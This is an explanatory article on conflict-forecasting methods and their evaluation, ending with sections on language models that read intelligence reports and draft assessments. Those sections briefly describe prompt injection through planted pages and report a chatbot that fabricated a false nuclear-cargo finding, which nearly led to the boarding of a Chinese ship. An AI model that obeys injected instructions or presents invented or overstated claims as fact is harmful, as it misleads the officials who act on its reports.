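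Von der Maase compared HydraNet with the 2020 version of VIEWS, which had hundreds of features, and with a rule that assumes no change. The main measure was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how well a model ranks the cells that turn violent above the others. Random guessing would score about 0.005. For violence that involves a state, HydraNet scored 0.304, VIEWS 0.272 and the no-change rule 0.13. HydraNet's lead over VIEWS was larger for fighting between non-state groups, where HydraNet scored 0.134 and VIEWS 0.047.

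On the Brier score, which measures errors in the probabilities themselves, HydraNet did worse than VIEWS for all three types of violence. For violence that involves a state, it also did worse than the no-change rule. The paper's own results therefore do not fully support its claim that HydraNet achieves state-of-the-art performance on every task. An aid agency could use HydraNet's risk ranking to choose ten districts to visit, but it would need better probabilities if it evacuated its staff whenever the risk passed 20 per cent.

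HydraNet's forecasts also become less reliable the further ahead they go. For violence involving a state, average precision fell from about 0.6 at the start of the forecast period to below 0.25 after three years. Each month has only one average-precision score, so the results do not show whether the network was better at predicting new violence or the continuation of existing violence.

| | Munich tree model | HydraNet |
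|---|---|---|
| Data | Past violence, geography, population, climate, some economic data | Past deaths only |
| Horizon | 3 to 14 months | 1 to 36 months |
| Test years | 2018–2023 | 2016–2018 |
| Compared with | Five simple rules | VIEWS 2020 and a no-change rule |
| Main result | Better than every rule on the main score, by small margins | Better ranking than VIEWS, worse probabilities |

These tests use different years and measures, so they do not show which method is better. Mittermaier and colleagues wrote that deep learning had not yet fulfilled its potential in conflict forecasting, probably because conflict is so rare. HydraNet's results suggest that a deep network can at least compete while using far less varied data.

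### Why recent violence is the strongest predictor

In *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) also found that models using only recent violence predicted conflict as well as or better than complex models across several countries and set-ups. Adding slow-moving social or economic data often improved the forecasts little or made them worse.

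Mittermaier and Gottwick ran a similar test on West Africa. They trained random forests with different groups of features on data from 2012 to 2019, then forecast communal violence in 2020. Without data on past violence, adding environmental features such as rainfall, or political ones such as trust in local leaders, improved the forecasts. Once the model included past violence, neither group made a real difference. Results often varied more between repeated runs of the same model than between models with different features.

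Past violence is a useful predictor partly because violence tends to cause more violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (von der Maase, 2025) reviews research on this "conflict trap". Weapons stay in circulation, former fighters struggle to return to civilian life, grievances grow, and people who profit from war may obstruct a peace deal. Damage to trade and infrastructure also makes a country poorer, which raises the risk of further fighting. The effect weakens each year, but researchers have found traces of it 25 years later. Fighters, weapons and grievances can also cross into neighbouring areas, so nearby violence is a useful predictor too.

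A second reason is that past violence stands in for causes that nobody has measured. No dataset records every collapsed ceasefire or every local official who loses control of a town, but some of these events soon show up in the data as deaths. Rainfall or poor government may also have contributed to past fighting. If so, the record of that fighting already contains much of their effect, and adding them separately gives the model little new information. The West African test therefore does not rule them out as causes of conflict.

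The third reason is that death counts, unlike annual national statistics, are available for each month and cell. A figure that barely changes can help explain why one country is more dangerous than another, but not why violence starts in June rather than March.

Relying on past violence can also lead a forecast to identify the right area but warn about too much of it. Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, gives the example of the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS spread the previous year's violence over the surrounding area and predicted more than seven deaths in 19 cells, but only seven cells reached that level. Schincariol's own model, which looks for similar patterns of violence in history and uses what followed them, predicted eight such cells, though Schincariol also chose the example.

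### The onset problem

Past violence is least useful for predicting new conflict in a peaceful place, which is where an early warning would be most valuable. After ten years of peace, a place has no recent violence for a model to learn from, so its record looks much like those of many places that will stay peaceful.

Mueller and Rauh measured how much harder it is to forecast conflict in countries without recent violence. They counted an onset whenever a country recorded at least one death in armed conflict after a month without any. Right after violence stopped, the chance of it starting again was close to 40 per cent, and almost 90 per cent of all onsets came within two years of the previous violence. After ten years of peace, the risk was only about 0.2 per cent a month.

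They then tested a random forest on every month from February 2005 to August 2020, retraining it each month on the data available at the time. One version used only the time since earlier violence. Its AUC was 0.92 across all cases, which means it would rate a random month before an onset as riskier than a random peaceful month 92 per cent of the time. For countries with at least ten years of peace, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

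News reports helped close this gap. Mueller and Rauh collected more than four million articles on about 190 countries from sources such as the New York Times and BBC Monitoring. Software sorted the articles' words into 30 topics, and the model used each topic's share of a country's news. It scored 0.79 for the countries with ten years of peace. Across all cases, adding the news to the record of violence made no significant difference, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the benefit.

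One obvious signal was newspaper coverage of terrorism, which was almost twice as high in the month before violence broke out in a long-peaceful country as in other months. A drop in stories about trade, the economy and international relations was also a signal. Adding the prices of 60 commodities, or standard measures such as child mortality and the type of government, did not consistently improve the forecasts.

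A score of 0.79 is a clear improvement, but it does not mean that the model can predict exactly where the next war will start. With a risk of 0.2 per cent, 1,000 country-months contain about two onsets. If a system flagged the riskiest 100 and caught both, 98 of its alarms would still be false. Many onsets are also small, since a single death in a terrorist attack counts as one. Mueller and Rauh report similar performance for outbreaks with at least 50 deaths in a month, but that version of the model could also use lower levels of violence as a warning sign.

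*From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) uses news text in more detail than earlier work to forecast whether fighting between particular pairs of opponents will escalate or ease, up to three months ahead. In some of its examples, the signal from news text changed before the long-term trend in violence did. This could help with forecasting sudden changes in an existing conflict. It is probably less useful for forecasting new conflicts in peaceful countries, because the opponents may not have formed an armed group yet and reporters may not be writing about them.

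Predicting the onset of war may become easier as models get better at using text, but better software alone cannot remove the difficulty, because there are few onsets to learn from and each may have different causes. For now, a forecast that a war will continue deserves more trust than a forecast that a new one will begin, even when both come from the same model.

### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection avoids part of this problem because it does not need examples of past onsets. A program learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. A forecast might give a 5 per cent chance of violence next month, whereas an anomaly detector shows only that something unusual is happening now. An analyst still has to find out what it is and whether it is dangerous.

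In *Bayesian Deep Count Regression and Anomaly Detection*, Huang, Chen and Scott (2026) analysed GDELT's records of news events. They divided an area that includes much of Europe and the Middle East into 40 regions and counted four types of event, such as threats and fighting, for seven actors in each region. This produced 1,120 weekly counts. For each count, a model uses past weeks to predict a range for the coming week. The system raises a flag if the actual count is above a level that it had a predicted 2.5 per cent chance of exceeding.

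Even if all the ranges are correct, this rule could produce up to 28 flags in an ordinary week (1,120 × 0.025). Analysts would need to rank them, and Huang and colleagues provide a score for this based on how unlikely each count was. The flags appear only once the unusual events are in the news, and a jump in news coverage alone can trigger them.

The width of the predicted range also affects how often a model flags a week as unusual. In a simulation, Huang and colleagues found that one model's ranges were too narrow, so it flagged too many weeks. Another model used 99 possible predictors without filtering out the irrelevant ones, and its ranges were so wide that it rarely flagged anything. The second model would look reliable if it were judged only by its number of false alarms.

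Military activity can be a more direct source than news. In *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025) looked for warning signs in the orbits of Russian space objects before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They used public tracking data on 2,544 objects and trained a separate neural network for each. Each network learned to compress and reconstruct six numbers that describe its object's orbit. The program counted a new observation as an anomaly if the network reconstructed it badly.

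The share of anomalies rose from 0.19 per cent between February and August 2021 to 3.01 per cent in the six months before the invasion and 27.83 per cent in the two years after it. Kurtenbach and colleagues see this as strong evidence that Russia changed how it used its satellites, and suggest that similar changes could warn of future wars.

The comparison has a serious flaw because the networks' training data included the earlier period, when the rate was low, but not the later ones. A network usually reconstructs familiar data better, so the rate could have risen without any preparation for war. Orbits also drift, which might explain part of the further rise after the invasion. The study covers a single war and includes no comparison with another country's satellites or with a period that ended peacefully. One unusual pattern just before the invasion came mainly from a small educational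 satellite built by a university in Samara. The authors present this as an example of the method finding an object worth investigating, but an analyst could easily waste time on a harmless satellite like this one.

### Raven Sentry

Raven Sentry, the US military's warning tool in Afghanistan, combined anomaly detection with forecasting. Thomas Spahr, a US Army intelligence officer, described it in 2024 in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. Work on it began in 2019, when the United States was reducing its forces and expected to have fewer people and sensors to watch for attacks. A small group of officers developed it with engineers from private companies.

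The system used mostly unclassified information. Its inputs included records of earlier attacks, the weather, important dates, news and social media reports, and commercial satellite images. It searched for unusual activity near places where insurgents had gathered before, and estimated the risk of attacks on district and provincial centres. Spahr noted that certain attacks took place at the same locations and times of year as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, there was little moonlight and it was not raining.

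Raven Sentry alerted analysts but did not order any response. The analysts could compare each warning with other intelligence and decide whether to pass it on. Spahr saw the system as a way to help analysts work faster, and warned against relying on it without human judgement.

According to Spahr, Raven Sentry was about 70 per cent accurate by October 2020, similar to human analysts, and worked much faster. The Economist explained in 2024 that this meant that when the system gave an attack a high probability, of 80 to 90 per cent, an attack followed about 70 per cent of the time. On this reading, the figure is the system's precision, the share of its alarms that were right, and its probabilities were somewhat too high.

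That figure leaves out the attacks the system missed. A system that gave ten warnings and was right about seven would have a precision of 70 per cent even if another 90 attacks came without warning. The figure also doesn't account for the base rate. The Taliban attacked often in 2020, and in a district with an attack in six weeks out of ten, someone who predicted one every week would be right 60 per cent of the time. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the area and the length of the period each warning covered. It also counts warnings as wrong if they led the insurgents to call off an attack.

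The project ended with the US withdrawal in August 2021, which left little time to answer these questions. The Taliban might also have changed their behaviour if they had learned which signs the system used. Raven Sentry had thousands of earlier attacks from a long war to learn from, so its record is evidence that software can help predict the next attack in an existing conflict. It is much weaker evidence that a similar system could warn of a new conflict.

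## Measuring forecasts and deciding when to raise an alarm

An official who receives a conflict forecast needs to know how reliable such forecasts have been and how high the probability must be to justify a response. Both are harder to work out for wars than for rain, because wars are rare and a government that responds to a warning may change the outcome.

### Scoring a probability

A single event cannot prove a probability right or wrong. If a model gives a 10 per cent chance of violence and violence follows, the model may be poor, or this may be the one case in ten. Evaluators therefore score many forecasts and average the results.

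For yes-or-no events, a common measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if violence occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01 if there is no violence and 0.81 if there is. Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting the risk honestly. If the true chance is 10 per cent, a forecaster who says so will average 0.09, while one who says zero will average 0.10 and one who says 30 per cent will average 0.13.

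The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this idea to forecasts that give a probability for each possible death toll:

CRPS = ∫(F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the toll will be x or lower, and y is the actual toll. The term 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The formula in effect adds up the Brier scores for the yes-or-no question "Will the toll be x or lower?" over every possible x.

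Suppose a model gives a country a 90 per cent chance of no deaths next month and a 10 per cent chance of 100 deaths. F(x) is then 0.9 between 0 and 100. If nobody dies, the error over that range is 0.1 and the score is 0.1² × 100 = 1. If 100 people die, the error is 0.9 and the score is 0.9² × 100 = 81.

If the model has the odds right, its forecast will average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9. Someone who always predicts zero deaths scores 0 in quiet months and 100 in violent ones, which averages 10. So a forecaster who knows the exact risk scores only 10 per cent better than one who ignores it. The better forecaster can even score worse over a single year, because there is a 28 per cent chance that all 12 months are quiet, if the months are independent. With a 1 per cent risk of 100 deaths, the average scores are almost equal, at 0.99 and 1. The Munich tree model's small lead over simple rules could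 therefore still reflect real skill.

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, is not enough for a good score. A forecaster who gave every country the world's average risk would be well calibrated but would not distinguish Sudan from Switzerland. The CRPS also rewards forecasts that concentrate their probability near the actual toll.

### What rarity does to alarms

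An alarm turns a probability into a yes or a no. Because onsets are rare, even a system that catches most of them can raise mostly false alarms. In an illustrative example, 190 countries give 2,280 country-months a year, and 0.5 per cent of these, or about 11, contain an onset. A system that catches 80 per cent of the onsets raises about nine correct alarms. If it also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of the other 2,269 country-months, it produces about 113 false ones. Only nine of its 122 alarms, or 7 per cent, are correct.

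| Onsets caught | Quiet months with an alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 9 | 113 | 7% |
| 80% | 1% | 9 | 23 | 29% |
| 50% | 1% | 6 | 23 | 20% |

Reducing the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent raises precision to about 29 per cent. But a higher threshold usually also means more missed onsets, as in the last row.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The system in the first row is right in about 95 per cent of country-months, but a system that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.5 per cent of them and miss every onset. A claim that a model is "80 per cent accurate", like the 70 per cent reported for Raven Sentry, therefore means little without the base rate and the number of false alarms.

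Some technical scores can mislead in a similar way. Von der Maase lists an AUC of 0.948 for an earlier version of VIEWS, but an average precision of only 0.277. The AUC compares one violent cell with one peaceful cell at a time, so it does not depend on how many peaceful cells there are. Average precision falls when many peaceful cells rank near the top, and an analyst working down a list of alarms will notice them too.

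An alarm with a precision of 7 per cent can still be useful. In the example, it raises the estimated chance of an onset from 0.5 per cent to about 7 per cent, roughly fifteenfold. Whether that is enough to justify a response depends on which response the official is considering.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that acting costs C and fully averts a loss L. Anyone who acts pays C whatever happens. Anyone who waits loses L if the event occurs, which makes an average loss of p × L, where p is the probability of the event. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or:

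p > C/L

Few responses avert the whole loss. If a response averts only a share s of it, the threshold rises to C/(s × L).

In a hypothetical example, a war next door would cost a government $10 billion. Watching the border with satellites and extra analysts for three months would cost $2 million. If war came, the added notice would save an average of 1 per cent of the loss, or $100 million, so watching is worth the money if the chance of war is above 2 per cent. Mobilising the army would cost $3 billion and avert 60 per cent of the loss, or $6 billion, so its threshold is 50 per cent. An alarm that means a 7 per cent chance of war therefore justifies watching the border, but that chance is far too low to justify mobilisation.

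Watching can then change the probability. Suppose the satellites find field hospitals near the border, a sign ten times as common before an attack as at other times. The odds of war rise from about 1:12 to 10:12, and the probability from 7 to about 45 per cent. That is just below the threshold for mobilisation, so one more sign might be enough to cross it. But if the forecasting model had already used the same images, the field hospitals would raise the probability much less, and an analyst who counted them twice would overstate the risk.

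This rule is hard to apply precisely because nobody can reliably estimate the harm a war would do, and mobilisation may do more harm than expected by provoking the attack it was meant to deter. The rule is still useful because it explains why a single alarm threshold cannot suit everyone. An aid agency that wants to move some food closer to a border can act on a much lower probability than an embassy considering evacuation.

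Publishers of forecasts often leave users to choose the threshold, but PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) notes that a forecast is difficult to put in context without a threshold or baseline. The VIEWS team has been discussing a pilot of automatic alerts with HDX Signals, a service run by the UN's humanitarian office. It is also working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on a way to feed conflict forecasts automatically into decisions about early funding for food crises. Neither scheme had started, and the alert pilot still depended on funding.

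ACLED's alert system, CAST, uses a baseline instead. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the dashboard displays each forecast beside the country's recent average, and the user chooses how many months the average covers. That choice can determine whether a forecast looks like an escalation or a lull. If a country averaged 40 violent events a month over the past year but had 80 last month, a forecast of 60 is above the yearly average but below last month's count.

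Some newer models estimate probabilities that a user can compare directly with the C/L threshold. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), for example, describes a neural network that estimates the probability of at least 25 deaths in a country, or at least one in a grid cell, in a given month. The comparison works only if the probabilities are calibrated. A user who acts at 7 per cent will waste money if events with that forecast happen 1 per cent of the time. In a review for the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data, Caldwell (2022) listed unvalidated calibration among the problems with models that estimate conflict risk.

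### The VIEWS Prediction Challenge

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules of an open contest to test such forecasts, which the VIEWS team ran and the German Foreign Office financed. Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts. They had to use data up to April 2024 to predict deaths in conflicts involving a state for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Teams could cover all countries, grid cells in Africa and the Middle East, or both.

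The deadline was 23 June 2024, before the forecast period began, so no team could adjust its model after seeing the results. A single year contains few wars, so a model can score well or badly by chance. The teams therefore also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October.

The organisers asked for up to 1,000 possible death tolls for each place and month instead of a single best guess. They argued that a best guess is least informative in places with little previous violence, where warnings matter most, because it will usually be close to zero. Teams could still submit only a best guess, but the organisers then generated a spread around it that probably understated the uncertainty.

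The CRPS was the main measure. A second score measured how much probability a forecast had given to the range containing the actual death toll. A third measured the width of the forecast's 90 per cent range and added a penalty if the toll fell outside it. An expert committee, which included Caldwell and an official from the German Foreign Office's PREVIEW team, could also give credit for originality and reproducibility.

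For comparison, the organisers also scored several simple rules on the years 2018 to 2023. These are their country-level CRPS results:

| Rule | Average, 2018–2023 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.84 | 120.97 | 53.54 |
| Same toll as the last known month | 158.16 | 131.02 | 678.96 |
| The country's own past 12 months | 49.36 | 124.00 | 50.36 |
| Random months from any country since about 20 years ago | 56.17 | 120.25 | 52.72 |

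The top row shows the scores for a forecast of zero deaths. The error of that forecast equals the actual death toll, so these scores are also the average number of deaths per country each month. They rose from 24 in 2018 to 121 in 2022. Because scores depend heavily on how violent the year was, Hegre and colleagues warn against comparing them across test periods.

The rule that repeated the last known month did badly in 2023 because it forecast the extremely high toll of October 2022 for every month of the year. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, the rule that gave every country the same forecast did best of the four, because the largest changes departed from countries' recent history and knowing that history didn't help.

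The organisers called the rule based on a country's past 12 months "conflictology". They added it after the contest had opened, and credited Simon Drauz and Friederike Becker, who had already entered a model built on the same idea. In February 2025, partway through the forecast year, PRIO reported that conflictology was leading at both the country and the grid level. Two statistical models came next at the country level, one of which treats countries as moving between a few states of conflict. The Munich tree models were close behind at the grid level. The Munich team later took first place among the grid-level entries, but that ranking does not show whether it also overtook conflictology.

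Conflictology, the rule that led the contest at the country level in the interim results, could never have warned of a new war in a peaceful country. If a country has had no conflict deaths for 12 months, the rule's forecast puts the probability of any in the coming year at zero.

It could lead because the CRPS measures error in deaths, and most deaths occur in wars that are already under way. A model loses ten points if it gives no chance of violence to a country where ten people then die, and the same ten if it forecasts 990 deaths in a war that kills 1,000. A model that was good at forecasting onsets might therefore gain almost nothing in an average over all countries. One entry drew on more than six million newspaper articles, the kind of data that helped Mueller and Rauh with long-peaceful countries, and the main ranking could easily have hidden such a benefit.

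An earlier VIEWS contest, on predicting changes in the number of deaths, had a similar outcome. According to Hegre and colleagues, even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful, and most scored worse on common measures than a rule that always predicted no change. Future contests could score long-peaceful countries separately, though they would have so few outbreaks in a single year that luck might still decide the winner.

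### How the forecasts did in live use

PRIO states that, outside the contest, VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. These figures are hard to judge without a comparison, because wars tend to continue and a list of the previous year's ten deadliest countries might have done about as well.

The VIEWS list for 2026 did not include Iran, where the US-Israeli war began on 28 February. The tenth country on the list, Burkina Faso, had a forecast of 1,200 deaths, so the central forecast for Iran must have been lower. The model may still have assigned a small but sensible probability to a major war in Iran, so the omission does not prove that it was badly wrong, but a reader who relied on the list would have had no warning of the war.

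The list also shows how an average can hide very different possible outcomes. VIEWS forecast 28,300 deaths in Ukraine for 2026, less than half the 59,600 recorded in the first ten months of 2025. The model allows for the possibility that the war will end, and its forecasts tend to be cautious. If a war will either stop or continue at full strength, the average of the two may be a toll that nobody expects. For Sudan, the forecast for 2026 more than doubled within a month, to 4,300, a change that a user who checked only once a year would have missed.

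Schincariol's pattern-matching model was more accurate overall than archived VIEWS forecasts. This is consistent with the contest's finding that forecasts that use recent history well are hard to improve on.

CAST forecasts the number of violent events, rather than deaths, in four-week periods, and ACLED publishes how each forecast turned out. For April 2025, ACLED (2025) reported that CAST had predicted 14,267 events worldwide and that 542 more than this occurred, an error of about 4 per cent. The forecasts for single countries were much less accurate. Among the countries and territories with at least 20 events, only six were within 5 per cent of their forecast. CAST predicted too few events in Yemen, Palestine and Ukraine and too many in Sudan and Syria, and these errors partly cancelled out in the global total.

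The following month, CAST's forecasts for five countries were within 5 per cent of the actual figures, according to ACLED (2025). India, which exchanged strikes with Pakistan that May, was among the places where CAST most underestimated the violence. Five per cent is a strict threshold, and a forecast that is 15 per cent off may still be useful for planning. But these monthly figures do not measure how well CAST detects the onset of conflict, because they leave out countries with fewer than 20 events, where a new conflict would first appear.

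### Rhombus Power and the invasion of Ukraine

Companies that sell forecasts to governments may have better data than these public projects, but outsiders can rarely check their results. Balakrishnan and colleagues repeat a prominent claim from press accounts that the US firm Rhombus Power used AI to predict Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine. To test this claim, an outsider would need a forecast dated before the invasion that included a probability, a deadline and a definition of what counted as an invasion, not just a later press account.

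Other people did make public forecasts of this kind. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has the record of a question, opened in December 2021, on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. An invasion was defined as more than 50,000 Russian troops entering Ukrainian territory outside Crimea, even if Ukraine drove them back. The crowd's last combined forecast before the question closed was 89 per cent, which gives a Brier score of 0.012. Rhombus was therefore not alone in expecting the invasion, but the final figure does not show how early the crowd expected it, because participants could revise their forecasts until the end.

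American and British intelligence warned of the invasion well in advance, but the Ukrainian government and French military intelligence believed until the last hours that Russia was bluffing or would not dare. A correct forecast made months earlier would therefore have been valuable. The important details are when Rhombus made its forecast, how confident the firm was, and what else it was predicting at the time.

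It would also help to know what the model detected. The CIA learned a great deal about the invasion plans but never established when Vladimir Putin decided to carry them out, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Some CIA analysts later settled on the first half of 2020 as the most likely time. If they are right, a model that raised an alarm in late 2021 may have detected preparations for an invasion already decided on, which would be useful but is different from predicting the decision.

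Even a well-documented success would be limited evidence of skill. Suppose a skilled forecaster would have given the invasion an 80 per cent chance, and someone guessing 50 per cent. An observer who at first thought the firm equally likely to be skilled or guessing should raise the chance that it is skilled from 50 to only about 62 per cent after the invasion. Selection weakens the evidence further, because journalists will write about the firm that succeeded. If 20 firms each have a 10 per cent chance of making a correct prediction by luck, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will do so.

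A better test would include crises that did not lead to war. Russia also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then pulled many of them back. If Rhombus's system gave a low probability then and a high one the following winter, the two forecasts together would be much stronger evidence than the second alone. A firm with secret clients could still allow such a test by depositing all its forecasts with an independent body, which would score them later.

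### False alarms, and warnings that work

False alarms cost money and make officials less willing to listen. An official who receives ten alarms from the illustrative system with a precision of 7 per cent has a 46 per cent chance of seeing all ten turn out false. The system may be working as its designers intended, but in that official's experience it is always wrong. With a precision of 29 per cent, the chance of ten false alarms in a row falls to about 3 per cent.

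An official who was told to expect mostly correct alarms, and then sees ten false ones, has good reason to doubt the system. Distrust becomes harmful when the official ignores the eleventh alarm from a system that was only expected to be right once in 13 times. Operators can reduce this risk by stating the expected precision in advance and, when the probability of war is low, by advising officials to watch a country more closely instead of issuing a war warning. Human warnings also lose credibility after false alarms, as the Israeli chief of staff found in October 1973.

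The loss of trust can be added to the calculation of the threshold. If each false alarm does further damage D, acting costs C plus an average of (1 − p) × D. The threshold then becomes:

p > (C + D)/(L + D)

With C = 1 and L = 50, the threshold without D is 2 per cent. If D = 4, it rises to about 9 per cent. An organisation that worries too much about its reputation could set D so high that it hardly ever warns, which would keep its false alarms low but cause it to miss wars.

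A warning can look false because it led someone to prevent the attack. Suppose a service issues 20 warnings, ten of which would be followed by an attack if nobody acted. Governments respond and prevent six of those attacks, so only four occur and the service's precision appears to be 20 per cent instead of 50. If developers then train a new model on these records, it will learn to classify the signs that prompted those six warnings as harmless, and may give no warning the next time they appear.

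Correcting for prevention requires knowing who acted on which warning, and the VIEWS team mostly doesn't know this. PRIO reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts, but that political sensitivities usually prevent the team from learning how. Anyone who raises a false alarm can also excuse it afterwards by claiming that the warning averted the war.

A service can make that excuse easier to check by recording with each warning what else it expects to see if the warning is right. For example, it might expect an adversary to call up reserves and move fuel to the border within three weeks. The warning was probably sound if these things happen and the adversary withdraws after a diplomatic protest, but it was probably a false alarm if none of them happens.

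## Language models that read reports and draft assessments

A conflict forecast is usually a number for a place and a month. Someone still has to work out the reasons behind it and explain them to an official, which takes a lot of reading. *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence* (Coulthart, Keller and Young, 2023) cites an estimate by two intelligence scholars that an analyst covering everything about a single second-tier country would have had to read about 20,000 words a day in 1995 and closer to 200,000 in 2015. A language model can process that much text in minutes.

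US agencies were using such software by 2019. That year, in an operation called Sable Spear, the firm Rhombus Power used generative AI, software that produces new text, to write evidence summaries for potential criminal cases, according to Fortune (2024). Access has since become much wider. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy that aims to give leading AI models to three million civilian and military staff, at all classification levels. On 31 August, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Officials argue that AI speeds up battlefield decisions and that the United States must not fall behind China.

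### From a question to a finished report

A language model generates text by repeatedly adding a likely next piece to the text so far. On its own, it can use only what it learned from its training data, which stops at a certain date. Intelligence work depends on recent and often secret documents, so developers usually connect the model to a search system that retrieves these documents.

Suppose an analyst asks whether a neighbouring country's 4th Brigade has moved towards the border this month. The software might work through five steps:

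1. It turns the question into searches and retrieves perhaps 20 passages from thousands of reports.
2. It extracts the claims that bear on the question, such as "a convoy left the brigade's base on the 6th".
3. It combines the claims and has to settle any conflicts between them.
4. It answers the question, for example that parts of the brigade have probably moved 80 kilometres east.
5. It drafts a report in the agency's standard format, with a headline, key judgements and sources.

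Retrieval often fails by leaving something out. If the most important report mentions the brigade's commander but not its number, the search may miss it, and nothing in the answer will show that a document is missing. The search may also return an outdated record, like the one behind the strike on Minab, or a page that an adversary planted. A planted page can contain instructions to the model, such as to disregard other sources. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

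During extraction, the model can misread an accurate document. It might attribute a movement to the wrong country's 4th Brigade, or mistake the date of a report for the date of the event. It might also turn "the ministry denied that the brigade had moved" into a claim that the brigade had moved.

Combining claims is risky when several reports repeat one source. Suppose the analyst starts with a 10 per cent chance that the brigade has moved, or odds of 1:9, and a report of movement is four times as likely if the brigade has moved as if it hasn't. One report raises the odds to 4:9, or 31 per cent. Two independent reports raise them to 16:9, or 64 per cent. But if both reports come from the same villager's phone call, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 31 per cent. A model that treats them as independent will roughly double the apparent risk.

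The model may fabricate content when it answers. If none of the 20 passages gives the brigade's location, the model may still name a place, because a sentence that names one is a plausible continuation of the question. Developers train models to reply that the evidence is insufficient, which works often but not always. Fabrications, often called hallucinations, are harder to trace than misreadings. A checker can open a misread passage and see the mistake, but an invented claim either has no source passage or cites one about something else.

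A language model can remove signs of doubt when it drafts an assessment. "A single source of unknown reliability claims that the brigade may be preparing to move" can become "the brigade is preparing to move", especially if the model is summarising a text that is already a summary. A clumsy or hesitant draft used to give readers some reason to suspect that the author was rushed or unsure, but a language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones.

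Longer reports are also more likely to contain errors, and those errors are harder to find. If each claim has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a report with 20 claims has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one. A reader who checks three claims and finds them correct may trust the other 17.

Software can catch some of these mistakes. A system can link each sentence in a draft to the passage it came from, and a second model can check whether they match. This works better for misread documents than for missing ones, because the second model usually sees only what the search retrieved. If the two models had similar training, they may also misread the same passage in the same way.

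### An early trial of GPT-4

Coulthart, Keller and Young tried several of these tasks in 2023 with GPT-4, the model then used in the paid version of ChatGPT. They first gave it two news articles at a time, because it could not take in much more, and asked for short reports that began with the main finding. It produced about a dozen usable overviews.

Coulthart and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to apply a standard method called analysis of competing hypotheses to the question of whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. In this method, an analyst lists possible explanations or outcomes and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. The researchers gave GPT-4 the method's eight steps and some recent context. It generated three hypotheses and a table of evidence, and rated it most likely that Russia would use its nuclear weapons only as a bargaining tool. The researchers compared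 the result to a first draft by an entry-level analyst.

GPT-4 also had some success at critiquing assessments. Given the Iran section of the 2023 US threat assessment, it suggested clarifying how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon if it chose to. This use seems safer than drafting, because an analyst can ignore a bad criticism, while a false claim in a draft may reach readers unchecked.

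The researchers found that GPT-4 often indicated when a question went beyond its training data. They still considered plausible but false answers by far the greatest risk, and advised analysts not to use it as a source of facts. Their trial was preliminary, reported no error rates and did not compare GPT-4 with working analysts. Models have improved greatly since 2023, and the limit of two articles no longer applies, but an incident in the spring of 2026 suggests that the warning about plausible falsehoods is still relevant.

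### The Chinese ship

According to an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with AI. Their sources were four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

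The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and had intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Schuler (2026), summarising CNN's account in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the analyst asked a chatbot about this material. The system combined public information with classified signals intelligence (drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

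Commanders treated it as they would any other report and planned to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces part of CNN's text, in which two of the four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that military planes were in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

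One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to fighting. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* was more modest, predicting that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident.

The chatbot made the original error, but the drafting step helped it spread. A standard format suggests to readers that an analyst has weighed the sources and the report has gone through the usual checks. When formatting took an analyst an hour, it was at least weak evidence that someone had thought about the content. Software can now add the same headings and phrases to an unchecked answer in seconds.

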